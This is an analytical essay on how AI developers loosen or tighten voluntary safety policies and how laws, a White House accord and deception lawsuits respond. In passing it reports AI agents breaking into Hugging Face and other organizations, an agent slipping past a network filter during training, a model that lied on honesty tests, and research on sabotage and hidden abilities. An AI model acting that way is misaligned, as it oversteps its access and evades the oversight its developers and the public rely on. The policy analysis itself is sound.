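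Anthropic expected the level 3 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related matters, which was a substantial commitment. But the company might have built some of these defences anyway, since a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would have been disastrous for its business. Other developers have introduced similar classifiers, some partly in response to Anthropic's example.

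Anthropic also narrowed the security standard in the same month that the standard first applied. The earlier text had excused the company from defending against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, also excused it from defending against other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat involved many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to trick the model into bypassing its safeguards than to steal it. Outsiders can at least assess that argument, but the timing suggests that the old standard had started to look difficult to meet.

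An earlier revision followed breaches of the policy. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public history of the policy that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. Some of the tests also left out basic methods of getting a model to perform at its best, and tests in one area weren't designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed no more than minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the testing interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work.

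Anthropic reviewed its own breaches, decided that they were harmless and loosened the rule it had broken. Nobody outside the company had to approve that conclusion, though an independent reviewer might have reached the same one. Anthropic did disclose a three-day delay, which is more than most companies do, and six months may well be a better interval.

### Anthropic's pause pledge before 2026

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It added in a footnote that having dangerous models would not be acceptable just because other companies had them, since such reasoning could lead to a race to the bottom. Anthropic called the pledge perhaps the policy's most notable feature in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

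The pledge always had conditions. Williams and Freund found an exception in the 2023 text for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. Version 2.0 made the exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

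The broader exception was in a footnote, while the opening lines of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Readers had good reason to take this for a firm promise, and Anthropic did little to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

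### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company plans to keep the level 3 protections or better ones. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and at the higher thresholds they include security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic writes of the recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

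Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe. Anthropic must then match their safety case before it continues.

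These conditions matter most when evidence is scarce. Suppose Anthropic has three rivals with similar models. Two can show that their models are safe, but nobody knows what precautions the third has taken. Under the previous version, Anthropic had to keep its own safeguards unless it concluded that a rival lacked equivalent ones. Under version 3.0, it has no duty to delay, because it lacks strong evidence about the third rival. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions apply.

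Anthropic also added new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that covers the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it went ahead with them. If that explanation relies largely on the risks that other developers impose anyway, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who help choose the board. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it says the goals "are not hard commitments". It met two within six weeks by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

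Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does well on the record-keeping condition for prudent revision but badly on the notice condition. Anthropic keeps every old version online with a list of changes, and it explained this revision at length. But it announced the revision on the day it took effect, as the policy allows, and it can loosen a rule by the same procedure it uses to tighten one.

### The reasons and the replies

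Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 is that it can't make the world safe by pausing unilaterally. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, telling TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

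This argument works only if a pause would raise other companies' risk by more than it lowers Anthropic's. Suppose three rivals each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year and Anthropic has a 0.5% chance, for a total of about 3.5%. If Anthropic paused and its rivals took over its customers and staff, their combined risk might rise from 3% to 3.3%, which is still below the original total. The pause would increase the total risk only if the rivals' risk rose above 3.5%, and Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of this kind. Williams and Freund add that a pause would be a credible signal of danger and might push governments to act, a benefit not included in this calculation.

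Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't argue that they are safe, but the results don't prove that they are dangerous either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models come out before such studies are finished. This uncertainty makes it hard to persuade governments and rivals, but it is a weaker reason to drop the pledge, because the old policy already said what to do in case of doubt.

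Karnofsky described a more troubling effect of the pledge, which was that staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" because a model that crossed a threshold could force a ruinous delay. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Still, a firm promise can evidently corrupt the measurements it depends on, and people who argue for firm promises usually leave this out. Having outsiders do the measuring would address the problem more directly than removing the promise.

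Finally, Anthropic argued that it might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states (Security Level 5) is "currently not possible". But Anthropic also moved the lower Level 4 into its recommendations for the industry. RAND's finding about Level 5 doesn't show that one company couldn't reach Level 4.

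Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the last because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. But their own suggestions show that Anthropic had other options, such as promising minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve every model above a certain capability.

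Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the retreat. Gallagher quotes their July 2024 warning that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors won't keep funding a company that lets rivals overtake it. Anthropic says it acted before the conflict arose, but that doesn't refute their prediction, since managers can anticipate such a conflict.

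Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that a crossing was increasingly hard to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a formal case showing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. In version 3.0 Anthropic removed this threshold and kept only a much higher one. But it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had not found that the threshold required one, and it made sabotage a separate risk category in the new policy.

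### Moving the remaining threshold

The remaining research threshold also determines when the promises to delay apply. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that AI capabilities as a whole would have to advance twice as fast; some readers had thought the definition might mean doubling researchers' productivity.

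Anthropic went further in July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Suppose AI research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools doubled it back to that pace. The tools would then be responsible for half of all progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because two years of progress at the old pace would still take two years. It reasons that this trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, but it means that AI could do much of the research at Anthropic before either promise to delay applied.

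Other changes that spring and summer made the policy stricter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. If Anthropic removes material from a public Risk Report, it must now disclose that it did so. However, the company became less open with its own staff. It used to promise the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises it to at least 200 of them.

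### OpenAI's military ban and its clause on rivals

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from the forbidden uses in its usage policy, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. The Intercept noticed the deletion. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer, more general rules, and that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. A general rule against harm is easier to read, but employees can no longer tell from the policy whether the company may help an army plan its logistics.

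Anthropic loosened its own rules a few months later, saying in June 2024 that selected government agencies could use its models for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. The Future of Life Institute counts both companies, along with Google DeepMind and Meta, among those that once banned military uses and now seek defence partnerships.

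OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are better than Anthropic's old footnote because the public would at least learn that OpenAI had adjusted its requirements, though OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

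In the same revision, OpenAI stopped requiring safeguards against persuasion under the framework and left that danger to other policies. It also began to study new dangers, including models that hide their abilities during tests or undermine their safeguards.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including all four discussed here, made their pause pledges to governments. Each promised to publish a framework, set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model at all if the company couldn't keep the risk below them. The companies set the thresholds themselves, so a company can comply by moving a threshold. Even so, a promise not to build such a model is hard to reconcile with a policy of basing that decision on what rivals do.

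In its first framework, published that month, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model approached a dangerous level of capability before its safeguards were ready. In February 2025, on the day Google dropped its promise not to build weapons, DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It later extended the framework to cover manipulation, models that resist human control, and models used only inside the company.

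In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company couldn't reduce. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had judged that Meta had weakened this pledge, though the company had added provisions on losing control of AI.

| Date | Change | Tighter or looser | Notice given | Reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI deletes its named ban on military use | Looser | None in advance | Clearer rules; useful security work |
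| June 2024 | Anthropic allows some government intelligence work | Looser | Unclear | Benefits of careful government use |
| October 2024 | Anthropic broadens its exception for rivals, tests less often and adds a threshold for AI research | Mixed | Same day | First year's experience |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes safeguards depend partly on other developers | Looser | Same day | Safeguards protect society only if all adopt them |
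| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for state weapons programmes and stops promising to define each level's tests in advance | Mixed | Same day | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause on rivals, drops persuasion and studies new dangers | Mixed | Same day | Rivals may release risky models |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | Looser | Same day | Theft is not the main route to misuse |
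| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds manipulation and resistance to human control | Tighter | Same day | Research and earlier experience |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general pause pledge and adds Risk Reports | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | Same day | One company can't solve a collective problem |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its research threshold and strengthens its trust's role | Mixed | Same day | Readers' questions; hard to define |
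| By June 2026 | Meta weakens its pause pledge and adds provisions on loss of control | Looser on pausing, tighter on coverage | Unclear | Unclear |
| August 2026 | OpenAI plans to rewrite its safety rules | Unclear | Before the rewrite | Break-in at Hugging Face |

The companies mostly tightened their rules on what they study and report, but loosened their rules on when they must stop. A company that stops could lose its place in the market, whereas studying a new danger costs only a few salaries.

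### Keeping to the text

Companies can also keep a rule but interpret it loosely. Gallagher describes several such cases found by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks how AI companies change and apply their policies.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear, but nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the matter before the release.

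Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the model Google said it was based on. When the Midas Project asked about tests, a Google spokesperson first said that the old ones applied and later said that the company had run more, but Google did not publish them. A week later Google released a new model, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it.

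xAI's rule was the most exact, and the company still found a way round it. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, on the grounds that the limit wasn't meant for coding models. A later model came in at 49%. (Gallagher calls that figure an honesty rate, but she must mean the rate of lying, since she places it just under the limit.)

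The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules and may choose the worst cases, though anyone can check that 71.9 is more than 50.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness in Hugging Face's servers to break into the AI company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In the following weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found three such cases.

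On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, would reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, so the rules probably required some of this restraint. OpenAI released Astra in September but limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, which also fits the framework.

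OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that for two weeks it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These pauses followed a break-in rather than a test result, and OpenAI decided how long they lasted, so they look more like an emergency response than the application of a rule.

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about the model's unauthorized behaviour, according to KTVU.

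OpenAI's decision to withhold a finished flagship model was expensive, and critics who say that companies never give up anything for safety have to account for it. But OpenAI's 2025 framework had set no binding threshold for the danger that led to the decision. The framework required safeguards for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI, but listed models that undermine their safeguards only as a subject for research.

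### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the week that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it refused to give up its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, and the government labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain, which also threatened its business with defence contractors.

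The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require Anthropic to keep these limits, because it covers only catastrophic risks. The limits came from Anthropic's usage rules and its contract, and it could have made an exception, as it had in 2024. Mittelstadt holds that a principle is vacuous until tested, and by that standard this is one of the few principles in the dispute to have passed a serious test. But a company can keep one expensive limit while loosening another, so a single case is weak evidence about its other promises.

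Anthropic did not refuse all military work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also moved the start of training for its next generation from November to January. According to Scripps News, the company would use the six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. Amodei spoke of "costly delays", and Anthropic's new shareholders will bear part of that cost, since the company had gone public eleven days earlier.

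Anthropic's written policy doesn't appear to have required the delay. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no particular safety risk had prompted it, and none of the reports mention either of the situations in which Anthropic had promised to wait. Since April the policy had stated that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by July it said the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued.

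Defenders of version 3.0 can point out that Anthropic slowed down after dropping its pledge, and before a known danger forced it to. But the delay also weakens the case Anthropic made in February. If it can stop for six weeks while its rivals continue, it could presumably have kept a promise to pause for that long. The argument about falling behind is much stronger against a pause that might last a year.

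Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop its successors. He proposed that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too. No written rule required the six-week delay, so none specifies what Anthropic must fix before it ends. Amodei has said only that he may extend it.

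## When voluntary principles become law, and when they delay it

By the time Anthropic announced its pause in November 2026, a developer of its size had legal duties in California and the European Union, some of which came from AI companies' earlier voluntary promises. That supports the claim that principles prepare the way for rules. In Washington, however, President Trump and six companies had just agreed on new voluntary promises, while he continued to oppose a federal law.

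### California makes safety frameworks compulsory

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 and the legislature passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too burdensome for developers, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Newsom then convened a working group, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. He signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

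SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been publishing similar documents since 2023 and 2024. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a report on the model's capabilities and safety assessment results. About every three months, it must send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

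Under SB 53, the developer still writes the framework. It must review the framework every year and, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains, report major changes within 30 days. It must also publish a justification for them. This meets one condition for prudent revision, giving reasons, but not another, giving advance notice, since the public may learn of a looser rule a month after it takes effect. The law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its general pause pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 came into force.

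If a developer ignores a framework that is still in force, SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest developer subject to all of the law's duties, and 26 minutes' revenue for one that makes $20 billion a year. Fines can add up, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, but a fine of this size wouldn't persuade many executives to delay a flagship model. The law also gives people harmed by a model no new grounds to sue.

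The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how the law might work. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of skipping safeguards that its own framework required, it could also allege a breach of SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said the relevant passage was ambiguous and disputed the watchdog's reading of it. Before 2026 the argument would have ended there. Under SB 53 a court could decide what the framework meant, but only if the attorney general brought a case. Gallagher complains that companies are writing the standards by which others grade them, and a judge might well give a company the benefit of ambiguous wording, so writing a vague framework could help a developer defend itself in court.

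In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet OpenAI's own criteria for Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that the model met the criteria. SB 53 gave no one outside the company the power to classify the model.

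### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a framework that sets out risk levels, how the company will test for them, and which safeguards it needs before going ahead. Most of this is already in the companies' own frameworks.

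Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties behind it are mandatory either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way. A signatory can revise its framework, but the new version must still contain everything the code requires, and the signatory must send it to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. A signatory therefore can't replace a set of risk levels with a sentence about weighing benefits against risks, as Google did with its principles in 2025. The Commission can demand information and test models itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent is about 11 days' revenue, which is far more likely than California's penalty to affect a release decision.

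New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the penalties by 90%. New York did add an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Illinois has also made frameworks mandatory with its SB 315.

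| Law | What it took from company practice | Can a developer loosen its own framework? | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published frameworks and reports on new models | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Attorney general; no compulsory outside audit | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Frameworks with risk levels, tests and safeguards | Yes, as long as it still meets the code | AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
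| New York, RAISE Act | Published frameworks | Yes, much as in California | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |

These laws are the best evidence for the first-step view outside any single company. A legislature could hardly have turned Google's 2018 promise to test "in appropriate cases" into law, because nobody could tell whether a company had broken it. The frameworks were definite enough for legislators to require, and several companies had already shown that they could produce them.

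But legislators mostly adopted the parts that companies found easy, such as writing a framework, publishing it and reporting incidents. Neither state's law included the pause pledge, the most demanding part. Both states considered bills that would have stopped some releases but ended up passing disclosure laws. This fits the critics' claim that voluntary practice shapes the law that follows. Legislators may also have had good reasons for their choice, since "unreasonable risk" is hard to define for a technology whose developers can't agree on how to measure its risks.

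### What companies lobbied for

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 53 left out the requirement for outside audits, although Wiener predicted that the requirement could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He took the companies' concerns about SB 53 as a sign that it was "actually doing something".

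OpenAI's lobbying on California's SB 53 is the clearest attempt to replace a law with a voluntary arrangement. In August 2025 it wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI said this would avoid duplicate rules, which is a fair concern for a company with several regulators. But an agreement with a federal agency can be voluntary, so a developer could have signed one, owed California nothing further while it was in force, and then withdrawn.

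Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It preferred federal rules but said that AI development wouldn't wait for Washington to reach a consensus (La Nación, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). OpenAI later came to support the law too, and in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it asked California to add requirements to it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

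OpenAI may have learned from the incident. It may also have noticed that a law based on frameworks costs little for a company that already has one and more for a rival that doesn't. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The two motives can coexist, as they did when DuPont gave up CFCs. A company's support for regulation would be more convincing if it lobbied for a rule it would struggle to meet, such as one giving outside auditors the power to delay a release.

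### How the talk changed in Brussels

Companies can seem to agree with a regulator until it proposes binding rules. In *Talking Past Each Other* (FAccT 2024), Evers looked for this pattern in Europe by comparing what the European Commission, Google and Microsoft published about ethical AI between 2017 and June 2023. For each topic, she asked whether the three used the same words and whether they meant the same thing by them.

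At first, the Commission, Microsoft and Google mostly used the same words. All three named safety, privacy, accountability and fairness as principles, and all three treated unfairness mainly as bias that engineers could reduce. The companies' principles were too vague to show where they differed from the Commission's. For example, the Commission's 2019 guidelines called for developers to document their data and processes so that others could trace a system's decisions. Microsoft wrote that people should be able to understand how AI systems behave, and Google had no separate principle on transparency. Readers couldn't tell whether either company would accept the Commission's version of transparency.

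The Commission saw voluntary rules as preparation for a law, while Google and Microsoft saw them as enough. This difference caused no open conflict while there was no law.

The European Commission announced in 2020 that it intended to regulate AI, and proposed the AI Act in 2021. One article would have given authorities full access to the data behind high-risk systems and, in some cases, to their source code. Google and Microsoft objected to this transparency requirement on grounds of security, privacy and trade secrets. Another article required training data to be "free of errors and complete". Google replied that this level of perfection "is not technically feasible", and Microsoft said the rule would be unworkable in some cases and inadequate in others. Both companies wanted rules that specified a result and let them decide how to reach it.

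Evers concludes that the prospect of law pushed the companies to reveal their real preferences. Her evidence fits that conclusion, but she read only two companies' texts, chose the passages herself, and says she can't establish that the proposal caused the change. Companies also have little reason to discuss source code before anyone asks for it, so some of their earlier vagueness may have been innocent.

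Their objections also had some merit. Nobody can produce a large dataset without errors, and the final Act requires high-risk systems' data to be error-free only "to the best extent possible". Companies had spent years endorsing transparency without telling the Commission which kinds they considered impractical, and a draft law quickly got them to do so. Defenders of voluntary principles tend to overlook this advantage of binding proposals.

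### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump met technology executives to discuss AI safety, after months of incidents in which models had broken into other organizations' systems. He and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives its terms nearly in full. Each company promised to:

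1. run "robust" internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and after release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways
2. give an internal team the power to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work
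4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge, and doesn't name the auditors or tell them what to test. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as saying that lawmakers might eventually have reason to "codify these steps", and that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them. The companies that signed the earlier White House commitments in 2023 had said they would keep them until regulation took effect, but three years later they treated regulation only as a possibility.

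The third promise is the most valuable because California had dropped outside audits from its law a year earlier, so the companies were, for once, promising more than their home state required. But the promise falls short of independent verification. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the published terms don't guarantee that the auditor can examine unreleased models or that the public can see the findings. The terms also don't require a company to hold back a model while it fixes a problem. A company could learn from its auditor in March that its monitoring doesn't work, release the model in April, and repair the monitoring in June without breaking its promise.

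Supporters see flexibility as the accord's main strength. The Cato Institute argues that auditors can look for flaws before anyone gets hurt, without the government licensing them or writing detailed rules that would soon go out of date. If something goes wrong, the audit reports should help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord "is a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

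Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. The libertarian Cato Institute, which wants less regulation, also has doubts about the accord. A new laboratory that hasn't signed wouldn't have to be audited, and smaller companies had no say in standards that might later apply to them. The accord also doesn't settle who decides whether controls are "robust", or whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution. Cato fears that this vagueness would let the government punish companies with little justification.

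The accord has since become slightly firmer. On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates for some of the steps, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then too. The accord went from a general promise to dates in nine weeks, whereas the chemical industry took about sixteen years to require certification of every participant in Responsible Care. But the accord will face a harder test than hiring auditors when one of them finds a problem that a company would rather not fix before a launch.

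### Treating a broken promise as deception

A regulator doesn't always need an AI law to punish a company that breaks a promise. Consumer protection law in the United States prohibits deceptive business practices. To win such a case, the Federal Trade Commission has to show, roughly, that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that mattered to their decisions. A company can be liable for a misleading claim even if it made the claim voluntarily.

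The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke promises about privacy. In 2011 it charged Facebook with deceiving users about how it shared their data, and Facebook settled by accepting an order on its future conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Its voluntary statements had led to a penalty, but only after eight years, partly because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception.

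Cato suggests that the FTC could enforce the White House accord in the same way, because the companies made their promises in public. Duball notes that Trump didn't include the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Even so, Ferguson has opened an investigation into whether leading AI companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and he is a vice chair of the task force considering how existing liability laws apply to those companies.

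States have gone further. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, seeking up to $10,000 per violation on some of its ten counts, PPC Land (2026) reported. The complaint treats OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT as misrepresentations under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he alleges OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, and that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices in question. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after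 that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Bonta still has to prove his allegations. If he succeeds, the court order would matter more than the fines, because it would require working safeguards from a company that had previously only promised them.

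News reports describe Bonta's suit as resting on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, and mention no claim under SB 53. The biggest state case about AI safety so far therefore relies on laws that legislators wrote without AI in mind. One possible reason for leaving out SB 53 is that it defines critical incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury, stolen models or catastrophic harm, and the break-in physically hurt nobody.

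California's lawsuit against OpenAI also relies partly on what the company said about its current practice. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and with constant oversight. A court can compare that assurance with the company's records, but a principle about future conduct is harder to use, especially if it is provisional.

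The rescue-software company from earlier sections could make three different statements:

- "No version we have released missed more than 20 of 1,000 people."
- "We will not release a version that misses more than 20."
- "We aim to keep misses low, and may revise this target as we learn."

If the company has released a version that missed 23, the first statement is false, and a regulator can prove it with the test results alone. The second is a promise, and the company may have broken a promise it meant to keep. The regulator would probably have to show that the company never meant to keep it, or that it let customers continue relying on the promise after it had stopped keeping it. The third statement contains no number to compare with the result, and customers can hardly claim that a revision misled them when the company had told them to expect one.

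The company could also replace the second statement with the third on the morning of the release, so that its website never contradicted what it was doing. Privacy law partly addresses this problem. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading programmes, for loosening its privacy policy and applying the new version to data that customers had provided under the old one. Those customers had provided their data because of a promise. Most of the people whom an AI safety promise protects have never dealt with the company, so it is harder to show that they relied on the promise.

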